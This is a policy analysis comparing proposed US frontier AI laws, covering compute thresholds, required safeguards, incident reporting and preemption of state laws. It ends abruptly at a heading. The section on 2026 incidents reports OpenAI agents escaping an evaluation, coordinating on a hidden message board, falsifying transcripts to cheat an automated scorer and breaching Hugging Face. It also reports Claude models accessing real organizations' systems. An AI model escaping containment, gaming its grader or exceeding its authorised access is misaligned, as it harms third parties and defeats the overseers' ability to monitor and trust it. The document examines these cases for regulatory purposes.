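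Enforcement is another weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical way to check that a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed every training run. Executive Order 14110 at least required reports on large computing clusters, which could have pointed officials to companies able to train a covered model. The Romney group's bill had a similar rule for data centers. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act have neither requirement, and the FRONTIER Act's transparency report doesn't have to state a model's training compute. A company that wrongly put its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations would file nothing, and officials might have no reason to question it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents, which would help once officials suspected a problem.

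### Who could move the line?

Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, including one based on capability. It would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which requires passage by both chambers and normally the president's signature. The Romney group's bill also left the decision to Congress. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress any recommended changes, based on what models could do, at least every two years. Both methods are probably too slow to keep up with the technology.

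The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the thresholds would address the growing number of models above them, but would not extend coverage to dangerous models below them.

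The restriction also conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Advances in algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary couldn't do. The sponsors may have wanted to assure smaller developers that the law wouldn't expand to cover them. They could keep most of that assurance and still let the Under Secretary add a particular model below the threshold if testing showed it was as dangerous as those above it.

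The EU's AI Act is more flexible. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can update that number and add other benchmarks without the full approval of the European Parliament.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give American officials even more freedom to decide who is covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the technology and the need to cover companies whose work could affect national security, but the bill sets no upper or lower limit on the definitions. The Secretary could cover the start-up from the comparison by lowering the revenue threshold, or exempt most of the industry by raising it. A company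 near the threshold would have to check every year whether the law still applied to it.

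## How do the required safeguards compare, and would they have reached the incidents of 2026?

Most of the bills would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, but the duties would differ from bill to bill. In 2026 both companies' models broke into other organizations' computer systems during testing. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face to the government. The AI Kill Switch Act might have exempted the attack because it began in a test, and S. 2938 would not have required a report.

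### The safeguards side by side

The table compares five proposals that represent the main approaches. "Required" means at least some covered developers would have the duty, and "optional" means officials could choose whether to use the measure.

| Safeguard | Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | Romney group's bill (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) |
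|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission before release | Required (license) | Optional (office may review and prohibit) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Government testing | Absent | Absent (developer runs a federal test) | Required to take part | Absent | Absent |
| Published safety plan | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required for large developers | Absent |
| Outside audit | Optional | Absent | Optional | Required yearly for large developers | Absent |
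| Incident reporting | Required, no deadline | Absent | Absent | Required within 72 hours | Required within 15 days |
| Security of model weights | Absent | Required (federal standards) | Absent | Required in large developers' plans | Absent |
| Rules on internal use | Absent | Required during training only | Absent, but officials may request internal models | Required for large developers | Absent |
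| Shutdown capability | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| Maximum penalty | None stated | $1 million a day; ten years in prison | No maximum; at least $1 million a day | $1 million a day; for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day and ten years in prison | $2 million a day; $20 million under the emergency provisions |
| Responsible agency | New oversight body | New office in Commerce | Energy | Commerce | Homeland Security |

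From 2023 to July 2026, the main proposals gave the government steadily less control over model releases. They moved from licenses to a power to prohibit, then to mandatory testing, and finally to published plans, audits and emergency orders. The Gottheimer–Lawler and Sanders–Casar bills later reversed this trend by letting officials delay a release.

The safeguards also overlap very little. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require a working off switch, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require a safety plan. Even where two bills share a measure, the details differ. Lieu's bill sets a 15-day reporting deadline, the same as California's frontier AI law (reproduced by Counsel Stack), while the FRONTIER Act allows three days.

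Few of the proposals write a specific technical measure into the statute. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest, because it lists four things a company must be able to do to its system, but it doesn't specify how quickly the switch has to work. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights but doesn't set a required level of protection. None of the five proposals specifically requires developers to keep a model off the internet during a dangerous test or to monitor what it does online.

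Some of this vagueness is sensible. If Congress had listed required measures in 2024, it probably would not have anticipated hundreds of AI agents coordinating through a hidden message board, as OpenAI's did in 2026. But when a statute leaves out the details, someone else has to decide how much protection is enough.

### Who decides what is enough?

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who judges whether a developer meets it |
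|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework | Oversight body | Oversight body |
| Romney group's bill | Commerce office | Commerce office, using the developer's test results |
| S. 2938 | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Auditor for compliance; licensed verifier for adequacy |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security |
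| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Commerce, with the NSA and the Defense Department | NSA |
| Sanders–Casar bill | New AI department | New AI department |
| Senate duty of care | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would make most of the decisions first by writing the safety plan. The verifier would then judge the plan against its own proposed benchmarks. The Under Secretary could ask expert panels for advice on granting or revoking a verifier's license, which would help an office with few specialists.

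This arrangement lets the people who know the model best make the decisions, but both the developer and the verifier it pays have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements are therefore the most important part of the standard, and the bill specifies almost none of their content.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives almost every decision to one official, the Secretary. The Secretary's mandatory rule on off switches is due 90 days after enactment, but the government's voluntary standards for shutting down a system are not due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build the switch before those standards are published.

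### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability, and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. Later accounts describe hundreds of agents escaping from the test, while early reports described only one.

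*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could cheat.

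The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. They did not examine the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response to the attack, so the dates that matter most for a reporting deadline come largely from OpenAI.

The rest of this comparison assumes that each bill was already in force in spring 2026, with its regulations complete. No court or agency has interpreted any of the texts, and lawyers could reasonably disagree on several points.

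### Bills that regulate release

S. 2938 would have covered OpenAI, and the attack would have met the bill's broad definition of an adverse AI incident. But its text doesn't require developers to report such incidents. The ban on deployment wouldn't have applied either, because OpenAI never chose to give outsiders access to the prototype, even though the agents got out. The Energy Department could have requested the prototype's weights and records afterwards and used them in its yearly plan for Congress.

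The department might also have tested the prototype before the attack, but it would have had to act quickly, because OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June and started the evaluation on 8 July.

The Romney group's bill and the Warner and Gottheimer–Lawler bills all tie government review to a model's release, so reviewers might never have seen a prototype that OpenAI planned to keep for itself. The 2023 framework would have required a program for reporting adverse incidents, but it is too brief to show what OpenAI would have had to report.

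The Sanders–Casar pause is the only measure that would clearly have prevented the attack, because it would have made training OpenAI's prototype illegal. It would also have stopped all other training on that scale, including the training of models that never caused any trouble.

### The FRONTIER Act

OpenAI would almost certainly have been a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, subject to all of the bill's duties. The attack most plausibly counts as a "loss of control", which developers would have to report. The bill does not define the phrase, but its wording supports including an escape from a test. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the duty is not limited to released models. The bill also excludes tests from its deception category but not from loss of control, which suggests the drafters deliberately left them in.

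A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads the bill the same way and concludes that companies would have to file a federal report within 72 hours if any model broke out of its test environment. Its writer, who is not a lawyer, worries that test environments always leak and that companies would have to report every escape. The sponsors may have wanted this. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited that week's escape from a developer's test environment as a reason for the bill, though courts give little weight to one member's statement.

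OpenAI could still have argued that it never lost control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "real loss of control" as something that more capable models could make possible in the future. A company that can stop its test runs whenever it chooses has arguably not lost control of its models, even if they do damage before it notices. This argument is weaker than the government's because OpenAI had to notice the agents before it could stop them, and it took more than a week to connect them to the attack.

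The deception category fits less well. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but the falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. The government would also have to show that this deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

A report would have had limited consequences. The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment by a verifier. An emergency order would have required an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the public accounts don't establish either. OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day before it linked them to Hugging Face. The bill sets fines for breaking duties such as reporting or following the safety plan, but not for the attack itself.

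Of the bill's safeguards, the safety plan would have been the most likely to prevent the attack. OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, so the figure may be optimistic. If OpenAI had committed in its plan to monitoring every internal evaluation, failing to do so would have broken federal law under the bill. The bill doesn't require that commitment, though a verifier could have recommended it.

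OpenAI has since begun requiring this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools during training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The Under Secretary could put rules this specific into the minimum requirements and update them as models change, leaving developers less freedom to decide what is enough.

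### The AI Kill Switch Act and the test exclusion

It is less certain that Lieu's bill would have covered OpenAI. The bill's revenue test counts only what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means a single model, no model could meet the test in the year of its release, because it would have had no revenue the year before. GPT-5.6 Sol was new in 2026, and the prototype never earned anything. A court would probably avoid a reading that exempts every new model, but the sponsors should specify that the test counts revenue from all of a company's covered models.

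To be covered by the bill, a company must offer AI systems to third parties, but the bill does not apply that condition to each system. If OpenAI was covered because of the models it sells, its duty to report could extend to any of its systems that cost enough to develop. Broadband Breakfast instead describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would leave out the prototype.

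The harder problem is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole attack happened during a structured test, since the agents were working on test tasks throughout. The government could answer that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs, so OpenAI would have to rely on "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

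The government's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better. Companies need to be able to provoke bad behavior safely without reporting every instance, but that is no reason to exempt an attack on somebody else's computers. Still, the wording supports OpenAI's reading enough that a judge might hesitate to fine a company for relying on it. Congress could settle the matter by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

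The drafters probably weren't thinking about an escape from a test when they wrote the exclusion, which may explain the problem. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. Lieu didn't introduce the bill until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Broadband Breakfast presents the attack as the breach behind the bill.

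The exclusion also doesn't mention training. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for other agents during a training run on 12 May, and agents later reached the internet without permission. If those events amounted to pursuing an unintended goal, they could count as a loss of control. The bill might therefore have required a report on the agents' milder misbehavior in training, but not on the attack.

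### When would a report have been due?

OpenAI made its public disclosure the day after it discovered the link between its agents and Hugging Face. That was well within either bill's deadline if the deadline ran from that discovery, but staff had seen warning signs much earlier. The table uses 31 May for the first row because OpenAI gives the date only as late May.

| What OpenAI staff learned | Date | FRONTIER Act deadline (72 hours) | AI Kill Switch Act deadline (15 days) |
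|---|---|---|---|
| A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | By 31 May | 3 June | 15 June |
| A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Staff opened a security incident after an outage | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| Investigators connected the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

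Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The first three of the FRONTIER Act's possible deadlines fall before that date, but only one of the AI Kill Switch Act's does.

The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This wording favors an early start date, because the test is what a reasonable developer would believe from the facts, even if the actual developer drew the wrong conclusion. The strongest candidate is 27 June, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

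OpenAI would argue that the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. The law often treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so this defense might not have helped much. If the report was due on 30 June and OpenAI filed it on 21 July, it would have been 21 days late, with a maximum fine of $21 million. The AI Kill Switch Act would be more lenient toward OpenAI, because its deadline starts only when the company "becomes aware" of the incident.

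An earlier report might not have stopped the attack. The Under Secretary would have had to see a danger that OpenAI's responders had missed, using a report those responders had probably helped write. Stopping the evaluation would then have required OpenAI's cooperation or an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce.

### Claude's access to three organizations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but misconfigured third-party test environments had left the models connected. Paganini (2026),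 in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype.

These incidents fit the bills' definitions less clearly than the attack on Hugging Face. If testers tell a model that its target is fictional, and the model attacks the target as instructed, the developer has lost control of the test environment more than of the model. But Paganini reports that each model responded differently to evidence that the targets were real. The case for loss of control is stronger if a model recognized this and carried on, so the FRONTIER Act might have required a report on one incident but not on another.

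The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion would again be in dispute. A test with an accidental internet connection is hard to describe as a "controlled environment", but Anthropic could call it structured testing. All three incidents would probably have counted under S. 2938 because the models went beyond the scope their operators intended, but Anthropic would have had no duty to report them.

The reporting duties also depend on somebody noticing the incident. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifically requires a developer to search its old test records, as Anthropic did voluntarily. An ordinary audit might easily have missed these incidents, since a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the audits in the June draft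 of the Great American AI Act would have aimed to identify critical safety incidents. The yearly audit in the July bill instead checks whether the developer followed its safety plan. A duty to run automated searches of test records would catch more incidents than a small sample or a review of documents.

Neither bill requires a developer to notify an organization after the developer's model attacks it. OpenAI notified Hugging Face anyway, and other laws might require notice in some cases. But a victim needs to know quickly so that it can replace stolen passwords and fix the vulnerability, and a frontier AI law could easily require the developer to warn it.

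### Finding the cause

METR has called for independent investigations into why such incidents happen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

S. 2938 comes close to providing this access. The Energy Department could request a model's weights, training data and other necessary information, although the bill doesn't mention interviews. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but gives it no express power to run the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have broad access to a very large developer's records, staff and systems, but the verifier could judge the developer's precautions without finding out why the model misbehaved.

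Wijk and colleagues received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts because OpenAI agreed to provide them. A very large developer could not refuse its verifier this kind of access under the FRONTIER Act. But the developer could remove details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the published report, and after an incident other companies may most need those details to avoid the same mistake.

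## How would the proposals treat state frontier AI laws?

Suppose a state requires developers to publish a safety report before they release a model, and Congress then passes a frontier AI law that requires no such report. The federal law's preemption clause, which specifies the state laws it displaces, would determine whether developers must still publish the report. The table also shows the reverse case, in which the state rule is weaker than the federal one.

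| Federal law contains | State requires a safety report, federal law doesn't | State allows 15 days to report an incident, federal law allows three |
|---|---|---|
| A floor | Developer must publish the report | State rule gives way; three days |
| A ceiling | State can't require the report | State rule gives way; three days |
| No clause | Developer must publish the report, unless a court finds a conflict | Both rules stand; reporting within three days satisfies both |

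The last row reflects conflict preemption, a constitutional rule that applies whatever Congress writes. Because federal law is supreme, a court will set aside a state law if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A state requirement to file an extra report would rarely cause either conflict.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan, update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect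 on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish written safety protocols before they deploy a frontier model, and the National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a $500 million revenue threshold to match California's. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York allows less time than California to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. It uses the common threshold of 10^26 operations and, unlike the other two laws, requires large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

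### What the federal texts would displace

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | None expressly | Not applicable |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, section 9 (July 2026) | New duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No time limit |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | Laws less protective than the federal one | No bill text yet |
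| Senate duty-of-care talks (September 2026) | State AI laws, with no published limits | No published text |

According to Stan, the Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws, but nobody can tell which ones without a text. Anthropic's October draft would also override some state laws.

The June draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. The exceptions listed in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* included generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as product liability claims, and rules on how companies offer or use a model after deployment.

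The sponsors distinguished between state laws that the draft would "federalize" and those it would preempt. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, puts SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in the first group. The second contains two other California laws: AB 2013, which requires model developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, which requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. The distinction matters less to the states than the terms suggest, because when a law is federalized, the state's own version usually stops applying.

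The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the California and Illinois safety laws, but this is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' account. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws. A state could still have argued that requiring a developer to publish a report when it releases a model regulates deployment, which the draft left to the states. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written.

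The June draft's three-year limit was meant to keep Congress engaged, since the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing. The FRONTIER Act would preempt a narrower set of state laws but has no such limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) mistakenly places the three-year limit in the FRONTIER Act.

### How far section 9 reaches

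Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in its three areas. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The Act would probably not preempt AB 2013, because the training data summaries that law requires usually have little to do with catastrophic risk.

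The word "new" could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law passes, which would not affect SB 53, or duties that go beyond the federal ones. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan supports the second reading because it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The ban on *enforcing* such laws also suggests that the drafters meant to cover existing ones. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the laws in the statute.

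A larger problem is that section 9 would displace state duties that the bill doesn't replace. In the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the section's definition of a developer covers anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no compute threshold, but the bill's own duties start at 10^26 operations. The developer of a smaller but dangerous biology model would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose its assessment of catastrophic risks.

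A similar gap affects some developers of frontier models. Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. Its revenue makes it a large developer under California law, so it must publish a safety plan. The FRONTIER Act would not require a plan, because the company's spending is $100 million below the threshold for the middle tier. Limiting section 9 to developers that have the corresponding federal duty would close both gaps.

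The clause on incident reporting is also broader than the federal duty. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a material failure of a safety measure, and doesn't require any link to catastrophe. Read literally, it would stop a state from making a developer report that its chatbot's safeguards against encouraging suicide had failed with adult users, though the exception for minors would preserve such a rule for children. A state could argue for a narrower reading because the clause's heading refers to frontier AI, but a court might not agree.

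In other respects section 9 is narrow. A state could arguably still require a working off switch, set security standards for model weights or make developers pay for catastrophes, since none of these rules concerns disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. State whistleblower protections might survive for the same reason, which matters because the FRONTIER Act has none of its own. Developers would reply that one of the exceptions preserves state rules on using AI only if they impose no duties on model development, and that Congress therefore wanted to keep states out of development altogether.

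Timing is a separate weakness because Section 9 has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety plan. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could immediately lose its power to require a plan, and developers might not publish a federal one until 1 March 2028. According to Capitol Releases, the auditing institute AVERI wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready. That would be easy to write into the bill.

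States would keep a role in enforcement, since state attorneys general who opt in could sue under the federal law. However, a state's suit over a breach of the verification rules would pause if the US Attorney General sued over the same breach, and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal settlement might therefore end a stronger state case.

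### Trahan's floor

Trahan's November outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law and preempt weaker ones. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has also said he would reject a federal law that bars stricter state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.

If a federal bill sets a floor, courts need a way to decide whether the federal or state law is more protective. The July bill requires developers to report incidents within three days, compared with 15 in California, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. A court that compared the two laws as a whole would have to give up either the shorter deadline or the whistleblower protections. If it compared them one duty at a time, developers would have to meet the federal deadline and follow California's whistleblower rules. The second method fits the purpose of a floor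 much better, and the bill text should specify it.

### Preemption without federal safeguards

The proposals above would all pair preemption with some federal duties. Congress and the White House had earlier tried to stop state AI laws without creating such duties. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large tax and spending bill. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that late changes exempted state laws with criminal penalties, partly to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The original clause also threatened local rules, such as an ordinance in Portland (Hung, 2026).

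The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. It rejected preemption that offered nothing in return, but not necessarily all preemption. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all voted to remove the moratorium, and a year later they were negotiating a bill that would override state laws in exchange for a federal duty of care.

President Trump then tried to achieve some of the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Attorney General to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.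 He is right that an executive order can't repeal them, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

However, pressure can defeat state AI legislation without a court ruling. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department backed the challenge. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Akerman attributes the repeal to the lawsuit and political pressure. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI bill with public safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate.

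The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework would have preempted state laws on developer liability without creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a theory that federal law already displaces conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

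### One national rule or several?

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies operating nationwide need one standard. States may define the same AI product differently, and he says inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

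The estimate provides very little evidence about frontier laws because it covers state AI laws in general, and CCIA published it in November 2025, when SB 53 was the only frontier law in the country. The heaviest state duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so the concern about smaller businesses is weak for frontier laws. The three frontier laws are similar enough that a developer could follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

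Uniform rules could become more valuable as more states pass their own laws. If ten states each required their own audit, developers would pay repeatedly for much the same work, and the few qualified auditors would spend time on duplicate reports. A national regulator could also use classified weapons information that state officials don't have.

Opponents mainly worry about losing the only binding US rules written for frontier models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". But Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, considered the draft's regime arguably stronger than the states'. He noted that the draft would have authorized fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million.

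Even so, if the federal minimum requirements were lenient, a ceiling would stop states from setting stricter ones. Fiefia also argues that states can respond to new risks sooner, and told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides responsibility in roughly that way, although it would also block much of his own Utah bill.

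Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct contradictions. This would protect the public better than a weak federal standard that states could not exceed, and companies would at first face fewer differences between laws. But states could keep adding duties, so developers would accept stricter federal rules with no assurance that those would be the only rules.

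## Why had none been enacted by December 2026?

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026, with or without preemption of state laws. The president and the Republican leaders of the House didn't want binding rules soon, and the members of both parties who did want them disagreed about who should test models and what should happen to state laws. Both causes are well documented for September 2026, when Congress was under intense pressure. There is less evidence on how much industry lobbying mattered, or on why so little happened in 2023 and 2024, when the White House was asking for legislation.

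### Where each proposal stopped

The table shows who could have taken the next step for each of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Where it stopped | Who could have taken the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework (2023) | Never became a bill | Its two sponsors |
| Thune–Klobuchar self-certification bill (2023) | Approved by committee, no floor vote | Chuck Schumer (D), then Senate majority leader |
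| Romney group's bill (2024) | In committee when its Congress ended 15 days later | Nobody, realistically |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Senate Commerce Committee | Ted Cruz (R), committee chair |
| Warner's July bill (2026) | Senate Commerce Committee | Ted Cruz (R), committee chair |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Two House committees | The committee chairs, including Brett Guthrie (R) at Energy and Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | House Homeland Security Committee | The committee chair |
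| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal (2026) | Private talks | The three negotiators |
| AI Safety Board bill (2026) | Senate floor | Any senator could block it, and Cruz did |

Cruz appears in four of the nine rows. His committee had both S. 2938 and Warner's July bill while he was negotiating his own competing proposal. That gave him a reason not to advance the other two, but there is no public evidence that this was why they stalled.

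The number of committees slowed the House package. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena, because it covered subjects from teacher training to cybersecurity. Splitting it up let the research bills advance, but the safety provisions still had to wait for Energy and Commerce. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" in September. There is no public sign that the FRONTIER Act got the November hearing he had hoped for.

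Democrats were still arguing about jurisdiction after the election. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, an AP report. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported the idea, while Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Cruz said that taking the issue from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. The dispute shows that committee leaders care about keeping control of AI policy, but it doesn't show that this stopped any particular bill.

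Procedure is a weak explanation on its own, because Congress can move fairly quickly on an AI-related bill when its leaders want to. In September 2026, a group of senators introduced a bill on energy permits and data centers' electricity costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it about two months later, on 9 November, according to Crowell & Moring. That bill was probably easier to support, since it responded to voters' worries about their electricity bills without restricting AI models.

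### The years before Trump's return

President Biden's administration called on Congress to develop AI policies after his executive order of October 2023, and his party controlled the Senate. White House opposition therefore can't explain why no frontier bill passed in that Congress.

Schumer ran the Senate's main effort through a bipartisan working group, which held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and other guests. The group's 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the private format helped prevent legislation from passing, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals to push for them. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

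The private forums may have lost Congress some public support, but they probably didn't determine whether frontier bills passed. Blumenthal's subcommittee held public hearings on AI in 2023, including one on his licensing framework, and no law followed. In 2026 the public heard a lot about AI risks, and Congress still didn't act. The stalled bills that Hickok and Rotenberg list also concern other subjects, such as deceptive AI in elections and the protection of personal data.

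A simpler explanation for 2023 and 2024 is that Congress had almost no frontier legislation to vote on. Hawley and Blumenthal never turned their framework into a bill, and the Romney group introduced its bill in the last two weeks of the Congress. The public record doesn't show why either group took so long. Drafting was probably part of the reason, because the 2023 framework called for an oversight body and testing before deployment but left out most of the details a law would need.

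### The White House

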